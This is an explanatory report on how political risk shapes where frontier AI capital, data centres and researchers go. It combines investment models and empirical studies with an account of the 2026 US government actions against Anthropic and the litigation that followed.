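# Political Risk and Where Frontier AI Capital, Data Centres and Researchers Go

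## What can move, and what counts as political risk

Political risk is the chance that government action or political events reduce the value of an investment. The idea developed around mines, oil fields and power stations in foreign countries, whose owners feared seizure once they had invested. It now matters to frontier artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI models need a great deal of money, buildings full of specialised chips and a small number of experts. All three can leave a country or never come to it, and some can move faster than others.

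On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the two newest models from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In November the company raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors still bought the shares, but nobody can observe what they would have paid without the order, and buying shares is a different decision from choosing where to build a data centre or accepting a job abroad.

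### The terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Compute means the chips used to train and run these models, and the data centres that house and power the chips. A host state is the country under whose law a company, data centre or researcher operates. A developer can have several host states at once. Google is American, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its main office in London, where British law governs the people who work there.

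Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Political risk therefore affects owners and users differently. If a government shuts down one developer's models, the data centre's owner can look for another tenant. A county that blocks data centre construction hurts the owner first, and the developer later faces scarcer and more expensive chips.

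Political risk includes acts against a single company, laws that bind a whole industry, and events unrelated to AI policy. For example, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre building and disrupt investment from the Gulf. Companies that sell shares in the United States have to describe such risks to buyers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its position on AI safety. Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely the harm is, since lawyers leave little out of these lists, partly to protect the company from later lawsuits.

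### What moves, and how fast

A headline that AI is leaving a country could describe any of seven events. An investor may have put new money elsewhere. A company may have listed its shares on a foreign exchange, changed its legal seat, moved its headquarters, built a data centre abroad or opened a research office there. One researcher may have emigrated.

New money moves fastest, because an investor who has signed nothing can change plans in a day. It also matters more in AI than in most industries, because the stock of chips is growing so quickly. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that rate, chips not yet sold will make up about 84% of it two years from now (one minus 1/2.5²), so a country could lose most of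 its share even if none of its existing chips left.

A company's listing, legal seat and headquarters are separate, though people often confuse them. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, is registered in the Cayman Islands, has its headquarters in Hangzhou and lists its shares in New York and Hong Kong. A listing takes months of preparation and moves no staff. A legal seat is the place whose company law governs the firm, and changing it is mostly paperwork. SpaceX, the rocket company that now also runs AI data centres, moved its legal seat from Delaware to Texas within weeks in early 2024. Moving it to another country is harder, mainly because of tax, and leaves the company's employees, chips and customers where they were, so any law that attaches to those still applies. Moving a headquarters means persuading senior staff and their families to relocate, and a genuine move takes a year or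 more.

A research office is easier to open than to move. The company can hire people who already live in the new country, but it loses some of its existing staff if it closes the first office. A single researcher can move within weeks if the destination grants permission to work, so immigration rules affect the speed of a move more than distance does. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017.

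Data centres are the least mobile of the three. The owner can ship the chips, with a licence where export rules require one, but not the building or its grid connection. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction but slow compared with how quickly investors can move money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, uses a financial model of data centres to estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life.

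Renting does not free a developer from these constraints. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure. A tenant with that much rent ahead of it can redirect its next contract but would find it hard to leave the ones it has signed.

At these speeds, if a government act in June 2026 had persuaded several companies to build their next sites elsewhere, there would be almost no physical evidence of it by December. Share prices would react within hours, but they reflect expected profit, and a company can still profit from a country where it has stopped building.

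### Arbitrary treatment and strict rules

Arbitrary treatment is state action that singles out a firm or comes without notice, stated reasons, general rules or effective review. Each part of the definition gives a test:

- **Notice.** Did the company learn of the requirement early enough to adapt before it had to comply?
- **Stated reasons.** Did the government explain itself in enough detail for the company to answer or to fix the problem?
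- **Generality.** Does the rule apply to everyone in the same position, or to one named firm?
- **Review by a court.** Can a judge hear the company and reverse the act soon enough for the reversal to be worth something?

An act can fail these tests and still be lawful. US courts can ordinarily strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", but Congress exempted the main export-control statute from that kind of review. An act can also fail them for good reason. A government that learns of a dangerous flaw in a model may be unable to explain it publicly without teaching attackers how to use it, and giving a month's notice would leave the flaw open for that month. The tests measure how far a company could have foreseen and contested an act, not whether the act was wise.

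The facts are also often disputed. Anthropic wrote that the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that the White House had first asked the company's chief executive to patch or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive declined (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). If Sacks is right, the company had warning of the complaint, though perhaps not of the order.

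Strictness is how demanding a rule is, whether or not anyone can predict it. The European Union's AI Act is fairly strict and fairly predictable. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) criticises the threshold for missing small models that users modify cheaply, but a large developer can work out before training whether a planned model will cross it. In a hypothetical country with no AI law, where a minister could order any company's model offline by letter, the rules would cost a developer nothing in most years, but neither the developer nor its lenders could budget for the year in which the letter came.

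Companies tend to complain of arbitrariness and strictness at once, and the two complaints call for different remedies. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", which is an objection to arbitrariness. It also argued that the standard behind the order would halt all new frontier releases if the government applied it to every developer. This objection is to strictness, and it would stand even if the government had given a year's notice and a full hearing.

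### Where the money, chips and developers are

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, out of a world total of $344.7 billion, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). The Chinese figure understates national effort because it leaves out government guidance funds, through which the state invests in industries it favours. Lynch cites an estimate that these funds deployed $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023. Even if they had spent the whole sum in the last ten of those years, that would be about $91 billion a year, only part of which went to AI. Counting the funds therefore narrows the 23-to-1 gap in private investment but still leaves a wide one.

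Private investment in this sense also excludes what large companies spend from their own earnings, which is now a larger sum. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate spending on compute clusters by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Some of the American companies' spending goes to sites abroad.

The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as Germany (529), the United Kingdom (523) or China (449), according to Stanford HAI's chapter, which warns that such counts ignore size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that all the major publicly known AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of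 the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports from Epoch AI's data that China had three of the more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026.

Shares of computing capacity are more informative. Epoch AI's newest estimate, from October 2026, puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The group can work this out from customs records because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Buyers ordered most of those chips well before June, so the rise is not evidence of how they reacted to the government's order.

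China's share depends on what one counts. It has about 18% of chips, according to 何, but many are weaker models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 large machines, gave China 15% and the United States about 75% in March 2025. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who used Epoch AI's data on such machines, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems. The share is lower still by ownership, at just over 5% for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the smuggled chips equal 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI computing power, or about a third of China's total computing power. They could explain much of the gap between 5% and 10%, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

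Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier development, so none of these shares describes frontier developers alone. Many other countries have some capacity, but not much. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which 39 countries had public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing) and 30 of those countries offered the graphics chips that AI needs.

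Developers are concentrated in the same two countries. Stanford HAI's chapter lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Its web summary gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, a similar ratio. OpenAI released 19 of these models, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in Texas. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese newcomer, are both in Hangzhou. Nearly all of these companies depend on Taiwan, where none of them is based, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

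## How political risk enters an investment decision

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and whether the next ones go there too depends partly on how investors price the risk that a government will interfere with them. Economists account for this risk in two ways. If the risk is permanent, they reduce the income they expect an asset to earn to allow for its possible loss, which lowers what the asset is worth. If the risk has an end date, they estimate what an investor gains by waiting until the political question is settled, which may justify a delay.

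### Pricing the chance of a loss

Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion and earns C = $7.5 billion a year after running costs, forever. Let r be the return the investor could get on other projects of similar commercial risk, here 10%. A dollar that arrives t years from now is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Added up over all future years, the income is worth C/r, or $75 billion, today. Subtracting the $50 billion cost leaves a profit of $25 billion.

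Now add a hazard rate h, the yearly probability that the government closes or seizes the site for good and pays no compensation. The chance that the site is still running after t years is e^(−ht), so the investor expects C × e^(−ht) from that year, which is worth C × e^(−(r+h)t) today. The sum over all years is

C/(r + h)

and the hazard works exactly like an addition to the discount rate. With h at 5%, the site is worth 7.5/0.15, or $50 billion. That is what it cost, so the profit is zero.

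The same formula gives the highest hazard an investor can accept, which is C divided by the cost, minus r. Here that is 15% minus 10%, or 5%. A developer that expects to earn 30% a year on its outlay could accept a hazard of 20%, which is one reason building can continue through political events that would stop construction of an ordinary factory.

Little in a data centre lasts forever. For an asset that earns for T years the value is C(1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/(r + h), and the length of T matters a great deal:

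| Years of income | Value of $1 a year, no hazard | Value of $1 a year, 5% hazard | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3.93 | $3.52 | 11% |
| 20 | $8.65 | $6.33 | 27% |
| Forever | $10.00 | $6.67 | 33% |

If an asset earns its money in five years, a government has little time to act. Chips are closer to the top row, while land, buildings and power links are closer to the bottom rows. Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, estimate that AI hardware depreciates by about 40% a year. If a chip's income shrinks at that rate, its value is C/(r + h + 0.4), and a 5% hazard reduces that value by only 9%.

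The same arithmetic applies to a choice between countries. Suppose one country has a 2% hazard and another has none. For an asset that lasts forever, the safe country is the better choice if the site would earn at least 83% as much there (10/12). For a five-year asset, it would have to earn at least 96% as much. Chips are easier to move than buildings, but their shorter life means political risk gives owners less reason to move them.

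That protection is weaker for a developer that rents. A developer that earns $20 billion a year from its models and owes $12.5 billion a year in rent for the next five years has $7.5 billion a year left over, worth $29.5 billion today. If a government can stop the sales while the rent remains due, a 5% hazard cuts that value by 28%, to $21.2 billion. Anthropic's future leases are a commitment of this kind, although the contracts may let it leave early or sublet.

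Most government acts take only part of an investment's income. If each act permanently removes a fraction of the income, the investor multiplies the hazard by that fraction. A 5% yearly chance of losing a fifth of the income is equivalent to a 1% chance of losing all of it, and reduces the value of the $75 billion site to $68.2 billion. A 5% yearly chance of a one-month closure reduces the value by only 0.4%, if the customers return. So the direct cost of an order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 depends much more on how long it lasts, and on whether customers sign up with a rival meanwhile, than on how dramatic it looks.

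It is hard to choose a value for h, but past expropriations, in which states took foreign companies' property, give a rough scale. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, cite a count of at least 1,535 firms that 76 developing countries forced to give up their investments between 1960 and 1976. The firms' book value was 4.4% of the foreign-owned stock in those countries at the end of the period, or about 0.3% a year. Another estimate they cite, for 1956 to 1972, is close to 20% of all assets, or about 1.3% a year, though Cuba accounts for most of it. The lower rate would reduce the value of the $75 billion site to about $73 billion, and the higher rate would reduce it to about $66 billion.

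Neither figure is near 5%, but both cover only seizures of ownership. According to Thomas and Worrall, Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982. This cut what companies kept of each taxed pound from 55 pence to 25, though no oil field changed hands. An AI developer in a rich country has more to fear from acts like this, or from losing a market or a licence, than from seizure. There have been too few such acts against AI firms to estimate a yearly rate, so investors have to guess. Guesses of 1% and 5% are both reasonable, but they give results $18 billion apart for the example site.

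### The value of waiting

An investor can often wait a year before deciding, an option the hazard calculation leaves out. Waiting is valuable when the investment is hard to undo and the coming year will bring news, such as a court ruling or an election result.

A hypothetical project costs 100 and will be worth either 150 or 60, with equal chances, depending on whether the legislature passes a law next year. Its average value is 105, so building today has an expected profit of 5. An investor who waits will build only if the project turns out to be worth 150. That gives a half chance of a profit of 50, or 25 on average, which is worth 22.7 today at a 10% annual discount rate. Waiting is worth more than four times as much as building now.

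Another project also costs 100 but will be worth either 110 or 100. Its average value is again 105, so the expected profit of building today is again 5. Waiting gives a 50% chance of a profit of 10, which is worth 4.5 today, so the investor builds at once. The two projects differ only in the spread of their possible values. With an average of 105 and a discount rate of 10%, waiting becomes the better choice once the possible values lie more than 6 above and below the average. Unpredictability can therefore delay investment even when it does not worsen the average outcome.

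Strict rules affect investment differently from uncertain ones. If the project is certain to be worth 105 and the government imposes a rule that costs every builder 4, building now yields 1 and waiting yields 0.9, so the investor builds now. A rule that cost 6 would end the project. A costly rule with a fixed price can therefore lead to more building this year than having no rule yet, when a future one might cost nothing or 45.

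Postponing an investment makes sense only when the uncertainty is due to clear by some date. If an official can order a model offline at any time, this year or in ten years, the investor learns nothing by waiting, and the risk should be modelled as a hazard rate. The sensible response to that kind of risk is to build less, or to build somewhere else.

Delay also costs money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate for a data centre that opens a year late is one measure of the loss, and a developer racing its rivals may lose more. In the example with the wide spread, waiting is still better unless a year's delay destroys more than 26% of the project's value in the good case, and some AI companies may well believe that it does.

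Economists have argued over whether uncertainty lowers or raises investment, as well as by how much. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, trace the argument that uncertainty makes firms delay investment back at least to a 1983 paper by Ben Bernanke. They also note an older line of theory in which uncertainty can raise investment. In that theory, a firm that can expand cheaply in good times and shrink cheaply in bad ones benefits from a wider spread of outcomes, because it captures the gains and avoids much of the loss. A company that rents chips by the hour is somewhat like this, unlike one that builds a data centre and signs a twenty-year power contract.

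Governments sometimes try to prevent this delay with subsidies. In the example with the wide spread, the state would have to pay 17.7, almost a fifth of the cost, to anyone who built at once. According to *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital* (Julio and Yook, 2013), the economist Dani Rodrik calculated that in countries reforming their economies, even a 10% probability that the government will reverse its policy takes a subsidy of 7.5 percentage points to offset.

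### After the money is sunk

Both calculations treat the government's behaviour as a given, but a government chooses what to do, and its best choice can change once the investor has paid.

Before the $50 billion site is built, the government can demand at most $2.5 billion a year, because the owner needs the remaining $5 billion to earn a 10% return. After construction the owner has already spent the $50 billion, and if it can recover none of that by leaving, it will keep operating even if the government takes almost all of the $7.5 billion a year. If it could sell or ship out $25 billion worth of chips, it would leave once the government took more than $5 billion a year. The economist Raymond Vernon described this loss of bargaining power in 1971 and called it the obsolescing bargain. He was writing about oil and mining companies, whose wells and shafts can't be moved.

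Political risk can affect both domestic and foreign firms, and it can come from national, state or local governments, as in Shotts's (2015) model. For example, a county might grant a tax break before a building goes up and withdraw it afterwards.

A government's main reason not to seize a company's output is that it wants more investment later. Thomas and Worrall modelled how far this restrains it. In their model, a foreign company decides each year how much to invest, and the government then decides how much of the output to take. No court can stop the government from taking everything, but if it does, the company never invests there again. The government will refrain from taking everything only if its share this year, plus the discounted value of its future shares, is worth at least as much as this year's whole output.

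Suppose output is the same every year, and the government receives a fixed share of it and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. Honouring the deal is then worth ten times its yearly share, so the government needs at least 10% of output to prefer this to seizing one full year's output. If it values each year's income at only half of the previous year's, perhaps because it expects to lose office, it needs 50%. No company will accept that unless the project is extremely profitable.

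Thomas and Worrall find that the best arrangement starts with too little investment and raises it over time. The company pays the government nothing at first and promises more later, so that the government always has something to lose. They suggest this as one explanation for tax holidays. Investment also responds to good years, because high output makes seizure more tempting and the company has to promise the government more in the future to prevent it.

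In the model, this restraint can fail. If both sides know which year will be the last, the government will take everything in that year, so the company will refuse to invest in it. The same reasoning then rules out investment in each earlier year, back to the first. If the government is impatient enough, no deal may be possible. The threat to stop investing also loses its force once the company has carried it out. A US law once required the president to cut aid to countries that seized American property without paying. The United States invoked it only in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised oil-distribution facilities belonging to American companies. By Thomas and Worrall's account, Sri Lanka responded by nationalising nearly all the rest, since it had already lost the aid.

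The model is also limited by its assumption that the government only wants money, and so weighs this year's tax receipts against next year's. An official who believes that a new AI system will help attackers shut down hospitals may reasonably give little weight to the prospect of fewer data centres. Concern for its reputation is a good restraint on a government that wants more revenue, but a much weaker one on a government that is afraid, whether or not the fear is justified.

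Vernon's obsolescing bargain has exceptions. Thomas and Worrall cite doubts about whether it fits manufacturing, and a study of the Mexican car industry which suggested that power could shift towards the foreign company as local firms came to depend on it and lobbied on its behalf. They still think that it applies to manufacturing, and that opposing forces have to be especially strong to overcome it. Companies can also keep some bargaining power by placing parts of a process in different countries, using technology that outsiders struggle to run, or building in stages. In 1981 Imperial Oil cancelled its project to extract oil from tar sands at Cold Lake in Canada, after oil prices fell and the government brought in a new energy programme. It later resumed the work in six stages, so that the government would have a reason to keep its promises between them.

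An AI data centre falls between a mine and a car plant in its exposure to political risk. The investment in the building and the grid connection is sunk for decades. But the chips need replacing every few years, so a government that seized the site would soon own outdated hardware, and the owner can bargain again each time it decides whether to buy the next generation. The developer's most valuable assets, its researchers and its next model, are not in the building. A government that understands the industry should therefore be more careful than Vernon would predict, if its concern is revenue.

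### How much investment falls

Elections offer a clean test of the waiting argument because they create uncertainty on a known date and resolve it soon afterwards. Julio and Yook studied American companies' foreign direct investment, which means owning at least 10% of a foreign business, around 184 national elections in 45 countries between 1994 and June 2010. After allowing for differences between countries and for worldwide swings, they found that investment in a country was about 12% lower in the quarter before an election than at other times. In their earlier work on investment by companies at home, they had found a drop of 4.8%.

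Julio and Yook also found that portfolio investment, meaning purchases of foreign shares and bonds that the buyer can sell again quickly, did not change significantly around elections. This fits the waiting argument, which predicts that investors hold back when an investment is hard to reverse. The drop in direct investment was larger when the race was close, and they found no such effect when the winner's margin was wide. *Policy uncertainty, irreversibility, and cross-border flows of capital* (Julio and Yook, 2016), the journal version of the same work, adds that direct investment rose again once the uncertainty was over.

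The 12% fall in investment applies to only one quarter, and the countries in the sample held an election about every sixteen quarters. Even if companies never made up the missing investment, the loss over an electoral cycle would be under 1%. Elections are the mildest kind of political risk, since everybody knows when they will happen.

The main difficulty in this field is reverse causation, because politics affects investment but the economy also affects politics. Governments that can choose the date of an election tend to call it when the economy is doing well, and Julio and Yook found that growth was about two percentage points higher than usual before such elections. They therefore repeated the test using only countries where the law fixes the date. Investment fell by 9.5% in that test, so the timing of elections probably does not explain the main result.

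Baker and colleagues took on the harder problem of measuring policy uncertainty in ordinary months. They counted articles in ten large American newspapers that contained a word from each of three groups: uncertainty, the economy, and policy (such as "Congress" or "regulation"). To check the method, students read 12,000 articles, and the quarterly index built from their readings had a correlation of 0.86 with the automatic one. The index rose around wars, close presidential elections and the 2011 dispute over the government's debt limit. It did not jump during the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, which produced more than 8,000 articles, only 1% of which mentioned both the economy and uncertainty. Political conflict can get heavy coverage without making policy uncertain, and only uncertainty about policy gives an investor a reason to wait.

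The researchers then compared companies that sell a lot to the government with companies that sell little. When policy uncertainty rose, the companies with more government business cut investment and hiring by more, even after accounting for general stock market volatility. In a statistical model of how economy-wide variables follow one another over time, a rise in uncertainty as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 was followed by falls of about 6% in total investment and 0.35% in employment. The researchers do not treat this as proof that uncertainty caused the falls, because governments change policy in response to the economy and in anticipation of changes in it. The period also included the worst financial crisis in decades.

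### Risk that falls on one firm

A country-level index misses cases where the government targets one company. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019), in *Firm-Level Political Risk*, measured the risk company by company, using transcripts of 178,173 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from 7,357 firms listed in the United States. A program learned which two-word phrases are typical of political writing by comparing an American politics textbook and political news with non-political texts. It then counted how often those phrases appeared together with words for risk or uncertainty, relative to the length of the call.

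When this share rose, the company's stock price became more volatile, and the company cut investment, planned spending and hiring. Large companies also donated more to politicians and lobbied more. When the risk on a particular topic, such as health care, rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), a company was 11% more likely to lobby on that topic in the next quarter. The results held after controlling for whether the political news was good or bad, which matters because companies invest less after bad news even when nothing is uncertain.

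The most useful finding for AI is that about 92% of the variation in political risk was specific to individual companies. Changes over time that hit all companies explained less than 1%, and changes that hit whole industries explained 7.5%. Some of the company-specific share is measurement error, as Hassan and colleagues acknowledge, and the earnings calls show what managers and analysts worry about, not what will happen. Still, the result suggests managers worry more about attracting a regulator's attention than about the general political climate. A company can face a high hazard rate even in a country that scores as low-risk on a national index.

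Political risk to a single company affects investors unequally. An investor who holds shares in every AI company is mostly protected from an order against one of them, particularly if that company's customers move to another in the portfolio. Its founders, employees with unsold shares, and lenders lack this protection. Share prices may therefore react less than the company's plans do.

Hassan and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and reverse causation is a particular problem for frontier AI. The company with the most capable model attracts the most money and the most attention from security officials. A simple comparison across AI companies could easily link political risk to higher investment when both result from success.

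### Poor countries, rich countries and rival blocs

Much of the older evidence comes from countries very unlike the United States. *Political Risk, Institutions and Foreign Direct Investment* (Busse and Hefeker, 2005) covers 83 developing countries from 1984 to 2003, all with a yearly income per person of $9,075 or less in 2002. It tests how twelve components of political risk, each scored from 0 to 12, relate to foreign direct investment per person, controlling for income, growth, trade and inflation.

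Which components of political risk were linked to investment depended on the method. In a comparison of countries using twenty-year averages, only four components mattered (government stability, law and order, democratic accountability and the quality of the bureaucracy), and three of those were barely significant. In a comparison of changes within each country over time, eight components were associated with higher investment. The largest effect was for the index's "investment profile", which covers expropriation, the reliability of contracts and the right to take profits home. A one-point improvement in it was associated with about 21% more investment.

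This component is the closest to arbitrary treatment, so the fragility of its estimate matters. Busse and Hefeker's third method accounted for the tendency of investment to follow earlier investment, and for the possibility that investment makes countries richer and more open to trade. The effect of a one-point improvement then fell to about 12% over the same four-year period and was only weakly significant, although more of it would build up in later periods. The estimates for government stability and law and order held up better. Past investment was a strong predictor in every version of this test. This favours countries that already have a large industry, such as the United States in AI.

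Researchers also disagree about whether democracy itself attracts investment. Busse and Hefeker side with a 2003 study by Nathan Jensen and others that found it does. Another 2003 study, by Quan Li and Adam Resnick, found that democracy attracts foreign investment by strengthening property rights but otherwise tends to reduce it. Busse and Hefeker suspect that the disagreement comes from Li and Resnick's smaller sample, which ended in 1995. If Li and Resnick are right, investors care about secure property and predictable courts, and elections matter mainly because they tend to produce both.

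It would be a mistake to apply the 12% or 21% to the United States, because in Busse and Hefeker's sample a few points on a risk scale can separate a country at peace from one in a civil war. The studies closest to the American case are the two that use American companies, and evidence from other rich countries points the same way. Using OECD data on 16 countries from 1985 to 2013, Choi, Furceri and Yoon (2021) found that policy uncertainty in the host country reduced investment inflows. Julio and Yook found no significant difference between high-income countries and others in how much investment fell before elections, though they describe the pattern in rich countries as milder. None of these studies covers a sudden order against a named company in a rich democracy, or an industry growing as fast as AI. They are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

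The most recent model of the subject deals with AI directly but was designed for a different question. Toledo and Montes-Rojas divide the world into blocs and treat AI capital, such as chips and data centres, as something that countries trade. In the model, holding foreign assets costs more as the political distance between two blocs grows, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. They simulate an advance in AI that draws foreign money into a country, and find the inflow is 40% weaker at a distance of 0.6 than at 0.3.

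That figure is difficult to reconcile with the rest of their paper. They set the cost of holding foreign assets at 0.0102 × (1 + 0.0513 × distance). Increasing the distance from 0.3 to 0.6 raises this cost by about 1.5%, which is very small for a change meant to produce a 40% effect. At a distance of 0.9 they give the cost as about 0.048, but their own formula gives 0.0107. Until they explain the gap, the 40% is not a usable estimate.

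Even with the numbers corrected, the model would explain little about arbitrary treatment, because its only political variable is the distance between countries. An American company in America is at zero distance from its own government, however that government behaves. The model could help explain why Chinese and American investors have stopped financing each other's AI companies. The hazard rate and the value of waiting are more useful to a developer deciding whether to build its next site in Texas or abroad.

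## State actions against AI firms in 2025 and 2026

Investors have few cases for guessing how often governments will act against AI companies, and the two most important in 2026 both involve Anthropic. In February and March the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, shut the company out of its supply chain after a dispute over contract terms. In June the US government required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models.

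### The dispute over lawful use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the dispute, describes a relationship that had gone well. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

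In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

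On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The rule was strict but not arbitrary, since it applied to all suppliers and each could decide whether to sell on those terms. If the Pentagon had simply let Anthropic's contract end, the company would have lost a customer and had little to complain about.

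The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about how the military should use AI than about who should decide. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time when they wanted an exception. A commander can't sensibly wait for a supplier's approval in the middle of an operation. Anthropic worried that a promise to obey the law would protect people only from uses the law forbids.

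Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the government had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act by the deadline.

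### The president's order and the designation

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

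The last part was the most dangerous for Anthropic. Amazon sells cloud computing to the military and also built Anthropic's largest known cluster of chips. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have made Amazon choose between the military and Anthropic as customers. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that he had no legal power to do this because a designation could cover only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers later conceded the point. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and the government refused to agree to a court order against it.

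Although the instruction had no legal basis, law firms warned clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

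Michael completed a four-page risk memo on 2 March, the first business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the finding on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Michael argued that Claude was a black box controlled by a "hostile party", which might disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in an operation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to agreement on a new contract.

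Hegseth relied on two statutes. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, section 3252 of the military code covers only Pentagon purchasing, while section 4713 of the procurement code applies across the federal government. Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in the federal trial court in San Francisco over what was largely a single decision.

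### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, 27 days after the posts. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost everything and found that the government had punished the company for its speech.

Under section 3252, a supply-chain risk exists when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. Lin read this as aimed at covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government did not contradict, that it could not carry out the actions feared in the memo. It cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government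 then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only of the risk in future updates.

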